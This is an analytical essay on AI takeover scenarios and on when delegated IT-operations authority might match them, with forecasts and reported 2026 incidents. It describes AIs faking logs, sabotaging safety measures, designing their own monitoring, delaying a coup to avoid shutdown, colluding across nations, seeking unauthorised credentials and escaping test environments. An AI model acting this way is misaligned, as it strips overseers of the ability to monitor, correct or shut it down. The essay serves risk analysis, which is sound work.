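*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. During training, Alex has no connection to the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or return to an older version. Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and sets them to work on chips, robots and AI software. The copies are soon sending out designs, making financial transactions and ordering DNA and chemicals. Magma's researchers understand very little of this activity, so they judge it by crude results such as rising profits.

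Magma willingly grants all that access, but the copies have to take control of the checks on them. They might show researchers invented logs that look impressive, or seize and defend the datacentre that records their scores.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) describes the handover in more detail. By June 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which write, test and release code by themselves. Managers are reluctant to follow its advice on strategy until it builds a good record on short-term decisions. OpenBrain later trusts its models with decisions it cannot check. Malik's agents at Microsoft also earned trust through their record, but they had built it on the same kinds of repair they later made alone.

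In September OpenBrain's new model, Agent-4, runs the company's cyber-security, because it hacks better than any person and the company fears Chinese spies. Copies of Agent-3 read every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has nearly complete control of the company's computers. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always grant it, and the monitoring no longer works because Agent-5 designed much of it.

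Agent-5 gains physical power by convincing American military leaders that China is building terrifying new weapons. A Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing, and both governments let AI direct new factories. Agent-5 could plausibly have attempted a coup in December 2027, but it waited because people could probably still have switched it off.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) also begins inside a company. A model called U3 secretly gains control of its developer's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures. It then spreads to rival states and rogue networks, and war and biological weapons follow. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. It also reconsiders whether the company could simply shut Agent-4 down.

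Authority over IT operations matters most in these scenarios because the AI has in effect become the IT department, but only at one company or a few. Whether a bank lets an agent restart its servers makes almost no difference to what happens at Magma or OpenBrain.

### Access by hacking

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers many possible scenarios. It describes hacking as a way for an AI to get money, information, computing power to run more copies of itself, and control of automated infrastructure such as factories, laboratories, vehicles, weapons and power grids. Carlsmith adds that an AI could control automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour.

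An AI that breaks into a system doesn't need anyone to give it authority, but what it can do once inside depends on the authority people have already delegated to that system. An intruder can open circuit breakers through a system that controls them, whereas an advisory system only lets it read data and mislead the operators. Conventional control software already creates this risk. AI agents add to it because an intruder could take over their accounts, which have broad write access across many systems.

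In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman describes cyberattacks that take over physical infrastructure as one method among several, along with threats of biological weapons, robot armies, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. Scenarios that begin inside a company can also turn to hacking later, because the AI may need copies of itself elsewhere to survive.

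| Scenario | What the AI controls | Who gave it that | What it must take | Importance of IT operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Much of business, policing, government and the military | The institutions themselves | Nothing until a crisis, when it stops obeying | High in the sudden version |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Influence over society's main systems | Society, step by step | Nothing | Very low |
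| Cotra | A company's research and its datacentre | The company | Logs, scores and the datacentre | High, at one company |
| *AI 2027* | A company's computers, then arms factories | The company, then governments | The monitoring and the successor's goals | High, at one company |
| Clymer | Its developer's infrastructure, then networks elsewhere | The company, in part | Covert control and places to run copies | High |
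| Carlsmith, on hacking | Stolen computing power, money and automated infrastructure | Nobody | Everything | Affects what a break-in is worth |

### Six requirements

Authority is takeover-relevant if it is broad enough and hard enough to revoke that it would help an AI trying to seize power from people. The scenarios suggest six requirements for such authority.

1. Breadth across organisations. In Christiano's sudden version, people can't recover because so many institutions fail together. Alex starts in one company but reaches others through its designs, orders and transactions.
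2. Write access without effective approval. Agent-5 formally needs permission, so a rule that a person must approve is not enough. That person also has to understand the request and be willing to refuse it.
3. Reach into high-consequence systems, such as weapons, laboratories, energy and water. An AI without this could ruin companies but would struggle to defeat people who resisted.
4. Power over its own permissions, logs and shut-off. Officials in *AI 2027* agree on an emergency shutdown for any datacentre where something suspicious is detected. An AI that controls the monitoring can leave that switch alone, because nobody will see a reason to use it.
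5. Persistence once people object. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Dependence can have the same effect, if people can't afford to turn a system off.
6. Many agents acting towards one aim. A thousand agents making unrelated mistakes would cause a lot of damage but not a takeover. The agents don't need identical goals, though. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* want different things and agree to support each other against people.

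The last requirement separates a dangerous fault from an attempt to gain power. Carlsmith's example is an AI that runs a power grid and plans strategically to send electricity to only one of two towns, but never considers plans that involve seeking power. The other town would suffer badly, but engineers could still replace the software.

Not every scenario needs all six. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI systems don't need a common aim or control over their own shut-off, because society has come to rely on them. A hacker can start with no authority and acquire it. But an AI inside a company that has neither persistence nor control over its shut-off can be turned off, which is why Agent-5 waits. The number of companies that have deployed agents is therefore a poor measure of how close these scenarios are.

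### Objections and replies

Companies have strong reasons not to deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith agrees that people would not buy house-cleaning robots that killed cats, and he notes that two crashes of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion in direct costs alone. He worries more about systems that perform well in every test. If scientists bred chimpanzees that were cleverer than people and could design vaccines and win elections, somebody would use them even if they were known to seize power when they got the chance.

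Cotra likewise expected ordinary safety training to remove everyday faults before release, such as deleting a whole codebase, and to leave only the rarer danger of takeover. But in 2025 and 2026, companies released agents that deleted live databases. These failures weaken the argument that commercial pressure will keep unsafe systems off the market, and they make it somewhat more likely that people will recognize the danger in advance.

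Some people expect early failures to prompt a response in time, and Carlsmith takes this seriously. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. But he worries that a company may correct a model's behaviour without correcting the cause. A model punished for lying might learn to avoid only the lies that get caught, and more capable models would be better at predicting which lies those are. Careful companies also face pressure from competitors who take fewer precautions. Christiano adds that if people fix small failures well, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

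The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. Both companies tightened their safeguards after the break-ins, but OpenAI's new controls did not prevent later escapes.

A commenter on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a scenario by Holden Karnofsky, argued that developers could prevent most such failures more easily by hard-coding limits on what an AI can output. Google's cooling system has such limits. Carlsmith similarly notes that you can hire a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. But restricting access fails if the contractor is better at breaking in than you are at keeping him out, or if he runs your security, as Agent-4 does at OpenBrain. The objection is therefore strong against a takeover that begins with a cooling controller, or with an agent restricted to a list of actions that someone else maintains, but much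 weaker against one that begins inside an AI company.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is valid, because mass unemployment or failing institutions could interrupt the investment that progress depends on. In Christiano's story, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. This partly answers the criticism by giving each state a reason to continue, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them can.

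A power-seeking AI might also face rivals, including other AIs that people use for defence. Carlsmith agrees that this could make a takeover harder, but argues that if AIs compete mainly with one another, people can lose power even if no single AI takes over. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what people do even though no single person rules them.

The scenarios are also very specific. Cotra calls hers very unlikely in its exact form, and she expects slower progress and more specialised models. Christiano writes that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. This is a reason not to judge a company's permissions against one scenario, but it doesn't refute the general worry, since many different scenarios could end the same way. In May 2022, Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%,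 and asked readers to hold his numbers lightly. He also noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

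## When delegated authority could match those scenarios

Forecasts for 2030 are counts of companies and workflows, but the six requirements drawn from the takeover scenarios mostly concern what agents control and whether people can take back that control. All the forecasts could come true without most of these requirements getting much closer to being met.

### What the headline forecasts add up to

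Gartner's forecasts, as Kubermatic and Itential give them, put agents at 70% of enterprises by 2029 and leave 60% of IT operations workflows without a human in the loop by 2028. Suppose that the 60% applies to companies with agents, and that all companies have about the same number of workflows. Then

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

so agents would run at most 42% of workflows without a person's approval. The same sum for 2025, with under 5% of enterprises and 5% of workflows, gives under 0.25%. The forecasts therefore imply an increase of more than 160 times in about four years.

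Even 42% is too high, because conventional scripts handle many of the workflows that run without human approval. Gartner's revised forecast of 60% of enterprises by 2029 would lower the ceiling to 36%. The ceiling would rise to 60% only if Gartner's workflow figure covered all enterprises and every unapproved workflow belonged to a company with agents. The second condition is unlikely because companies without agents can also run such workflows with scripts.

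Whatever the right percentage of workflows is, it is a poor measure of how much power agents have. Suppose a company lets agents run 42 of its 100 workflows alone, and all 42 are jobs like resetting passwords and restarting test servers. The company could withdraw that authority in an afternoon. Another company lets agents run only two of its 100 workflows alone, but one decides who may access which system and the other deletes old backups. Its agents could do far more damage, even though the company counts as only 2% in the average.

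The percentage also doesn't measure whether people can take the authority back. That depends on who controls the permissions and whether staff can still do the work themselves, and a company could have problems with both even if only 5% of its workflows run without human approval. The percentage leaves out most high-consequence systems. For example, a water company's IT workflows cover its email and billing but not its pumps.

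Itential reports that its customer Southern California Edison, a utility, removed 90% of the manual steps from network changes "without giving up control". If that means an engineer still approves each change, the software does nearly all the work but has very little authority.

### The requirements one by one

| Requirement | Authority in 2026 | What the forecasts add by 2028 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
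| Breadth across organisations | A few suppliers sell agents that can change customers' live systems, but most agents only advise | Agents in 60% to 70% of enterprises |
| Write access without effective approval | Common inside AI companies, limited to approved faults at Microsoft, uncommon elsewhere | Up to about 42% of workflows |
| Reach into high-consequence systems | A few narrow controllers in plants, with separate safety systems | A warning about misconfigured AI, but no adoption figure |
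| Power over permissions, logs and shut-off | Amazon withholds it from its agent; some research models got past controls | Nothing |
| Persistence once people object | Owners could still pause their agents | More dependence, which nobody has measured |
| Many agents acting towards one aim | Thousands of agents work for one AI company | Nothing |

AI could gain authority over many companies' systems without most of those companies choosing it. Zhao and colleagues describe cloud services in which the customer supplies only a piece of code, and the provider decides where and when it runs. The customer can't restart a particular server, and the evidence needed to explain a fault may stay inside the provider's control plane. If the provider puts agents in charge of that control plane, thousands of customers will depend on AI decisions without having bought an agent. By contrast, if a thousand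 companies run agents that have separate accounts and no contact with each other, each company's agents have only a small amount of authority.

The write-access forecasts are based on formal approval, so an engineer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without reading still counts as a human in the loop. The 42% could therefore understate agents' real authority.

No forecast for IT operations covers weapons, laboratories or water supplies. The nearest evidence concerns public services. Gartner (2026) expects at least 80% of governments to deploy agents for routine decisions by 2028, and 70% of government agencies to require a human in the loop and an explanation for every automated decision that affects services to citizens by 2029. Gartner therefore expects approval to disappear from most IT workflows but to become compulsory where mistakes directly harm the public.

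AI models take power over permissions more often than they are granted it. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, all from the previous six months. In some, models sought credentials they weren't authorised to have or communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to isolate. Adoption forecasts leave out authority that models take without permission.

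Communication between isolated agents is also slightly relevant to the last requirement, a common aim. Agents that exchange messages to finish a task are not pursuing power together, but their communication weakens the assumption that copies in separate environments will act separately.

### Inside the AI companies

Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

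Anthropic rates tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where the model takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level where the model would find a problem, decide how to respond, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level. In terms of the five steps, an AL4 agent needs approval for the finished work, but it may take thousands of actions before then that no person sees.

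An automated monitor checks every action before it runs. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. At five seconds per decision, a billion decisions would take people 1.4 million hours to review, or a month's work for roughly 8,700 people, so human approval of every action is impractical at this scale.

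A second monitor reads the agents' records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review, and about 50 of those (one in 2,000) reach a person. This is review by exception with software doing nearly all the selecting, so people's control depends almost entirely on the quality of the monitors.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and research and development is mostly not operations. An agent that writes an experiment's code has no authority over the company's servers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has data closer to operations, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. AIOps software was also much better at monitoring systems than at changing them.

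How quickly this will change is in dispute. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible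 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. That is rapid progress, but agents that fail about two-thirds of the time are still far from fit to run live systems on their own.

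AI companies also have more reason and more money to use agents than anyone else. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. AI companies mainly work on software, which accounts for nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

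### Everyone else

Large clouds come next, since much of their automation already acts without approval. Malik acknowledges that Microsoft's network agents handle only some types of incident, and that people must still handle unfamiliar failures. Incidents that involve both networks and servers require separate autonomous systems to coordinate, which he lists as future work. This lack of coordination is inconvenient for Microsoft, but it also offers some protection because no single system can change everything.

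Telecom operators have more practice at delegating authority than ordinary companies, but they are extending it slowly across their networks. If the odds of an operator rating itself at level 3 or above kept growing at their latest yearly rate, half would do so in about 2037. That projection is shaky because it rests on one small change in a survey, but even Telefónica's more ambitious plan aims for an average of level 4 in only three countries by 2030.

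Ordinary firms are starting from almost no adoption. Half of enterprises would have agents in infrastructure operations by about 2030 if adoption matched SD-WAN's pace, or by about 2032 if it matched the pace of AI use among US firms. Giving those agents write access would come later. Gartner analyst Rob O'Donohue said that while not all AI was ready to deliver value, "humans are even less ready to capture value" (Gartner, 2025).

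Industrial plants are the slowest to delegate authority to AI, because engineers have to build and test a controller for each process. With safety systems kept separate, an AI could run many individual processes by the mid-2030s without controlling a whole site.

### The case that people will leave the loop

Christiano's and Kulveit's scenarios both depend on competition gradually removing people from decisions. In operations, the argument starts with speed, because when software can diagnose a fault in a minute, the person who approves the repair becomes the slowest part of the process. Gartner expects disruption to begin in these workflows, where approvals are frequent and timing matters, with authority moving to agents that act within set policies.

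Anthropic's agents already spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If they never had to wait, each session would take a fifth as long. The real gain would be smaller, because an employee can direct several agents at once and an idle session costs little. But the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take over half the working week.

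A company in this position can hire more reviewers or review less, and a competitor that reviews less will look faster and cheaper until something goes wrong. Habit also weakens review. An engineer who has approved 200 correct repairs in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully, so approval becomes a formality well before anyone drops the requirement.

Once that happens, the change is hard to reverse because staff lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, and companies train fewer replacements. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. The company was also growing and reorganising, so AI may not be the only cause. If the trend spreads, fewer people will be able to take over from the agents in the 2030s.

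### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them as separate processes, and argue that adoption can move only as fast as people and institutions change. They say adoption is slower still in safety-critical work, because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators intervene.

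They also doubt that companies would hand important decisions to an untested system. A system would first have to perform well on less important decisions, and one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail there. Companies have a reason to invest in better control because poor control is bad for business.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving every action, through monitoring, limits on permissions, automatic circuit breakers and formal checks of software. They expect more and more of people's work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. On this view, a fall in the share of workflows with a human in the loop need not mean a loss of control.

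### How both fare on the record

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the period from 2017 to 2023 much better. Vendors competed hard to sell self-configuring networks and automatic repair, but most customers kept decisions about configuration and repair for themselves. Telecom operators also compete with each other, yet all the ones TeckNexus follows had kept human review of exceptional cases.

Their claim that systems earn authority gradually has had a mixed record since 2025. Microsoft's trust levels work that way, and several banks cut their agents' permissions after incidents at other companies. But Replit's agent could write to a live database without first proving itself on smaller tasks, and PocketOS's agent gained access to one on its own. These were small organisations, with no regulator or cautious operations department to prevent this. The incidents still show that agents can get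 access through carelessness, without anyone deciding to delegate authority.

The argument from competition looks much stronger inside AI companies. The Decoder reported that the share of Anthropic's research led by agents rose from almost none to a quarter in six months, and that human code review became a bottleneck. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after their models broke out of test environments, which suggests that companies can stop despite competition, but both resumed most of it within weeks.

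The disagreement is over whether review by exception counts as control. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that a monitor checks each of Anthropic's agents' actions before it runs, which is more supervision than most human employees get. Someone worried about competition and habit could answer that a person sees only about 50 cases a week, chosen by software. The answer depends on how many bad actions the monitors miss. There is little evidence on that, though outside reviewers did find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

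Forecasts based on competition and habit therefore fit AI companies better, and probably the large cloud providers by the end of the decade, while forecasts of slow adoption are better suited to telecom networks, ordinary firms and plants, at least until 2030.

### Dates

Each range in the table starts with the earliest year that seems plausible and ends with the year by which the condition is more likely than not to hold, assuming governments don't forbid it. These are rough judgements based on the record so far. They cover only authority that people grant or carelessly allow, because an AI that breaks in doesn't have to wait for adoption.

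| Setting | Agents make most routine changes without effective approval | Agents in practice control their own permissions or monitoring | Owners could not afford to switch agents off for a month | What would move the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 2026 to 2028 | 2028 to 2034 | 2028 to 2033 | Earlier: work at AL5. Later: outside evaluators with power to halt work |
| Large clouds | 2028 to 2032 | 2031 to after 2040 | 2030 to 2036 | Earlier: one agent system for networks, servers and storage. Later: a major outage caused by agents |
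| Telecom networks | 2030 to 2037 | 2035 to after 2045 | 2033 to 2040 | Earlier: level 4 in network change management. Later: overall scores that stay flat |
| Ordinary firms | 2029 to 2035 | 2032 to after 2045 | 2032 to 2040 | Earlier: controlled trials with low failure rates. Later: firms withdrawing write access after incidents |
| Industrial plants | 2035 to after 2045 | No sound basis for a date | After 2040 | Earlier: one controller design that works in many plants. Later: a serious accident |

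The forecast dates for AI control over monitoring are earliest at AI companies because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If Claude also comes to write the monitoring code, and other copies of Claude review the changes, people could lose effective control of the monitoring without anyone deciding to give it up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. These evaluators would be well placed to notice a loss of control, but whether they could stop it would affect the dates more.

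The dates for switching agents off depend mainly on how much a company would lose by pausing them. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September and October 2026 was possible because people still did most of the difficult work. A month-long pause would be much harder for a company whose agents led 80% of its research while its competitors kept going. A month-long drill without agents, like Facebook's "storm" drills, would be good evidence that a company could still manage such a pause.

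A single supplier's agents could be making low-risk repairs without human approval at thousands of organisations between 2027 and 2030, since Microsoft already sells a product that can make such repairs. Supplier figures on how many customers use autonomous settings, and for which actions, would narrow this range. The breadth that takeover scenarios need, which includes authority over important changes, would probably take until the late 2030s.

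A language-model agent could plausibly have standing write access to the controls of a major power or water system by about 2030 at the earliest, but this becomes more likely than not only after 2045. A regulator's approval of such an agent would bring this forecast forward by years. Armed forces could move much faster under threat of war, and the record of commercial operations is little help in predicting what they will do.

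Forecasters cannot use adoption trends to predict when many agents might act together towards one aim, because that depends on how companies train models and how well they isolate them. Evidence that copies of a model had secretly coordinated for weeks on something other than their assigned task would matter more than any survey of companies.

The conditions also have to hold at the same time. Inside one AI company, the authority delegated to AI could match what Cotra's scenario and *AI 2027* assume by about 2028 at the earliest. It probably will not do so until after 2034, because each condition could fail separately. Christiano's sudden version also requires delegated authority in the slower settings, including power and communications. Delegation alone is unlikely to produce that before the late 2030s and will more likely do so after 2045.
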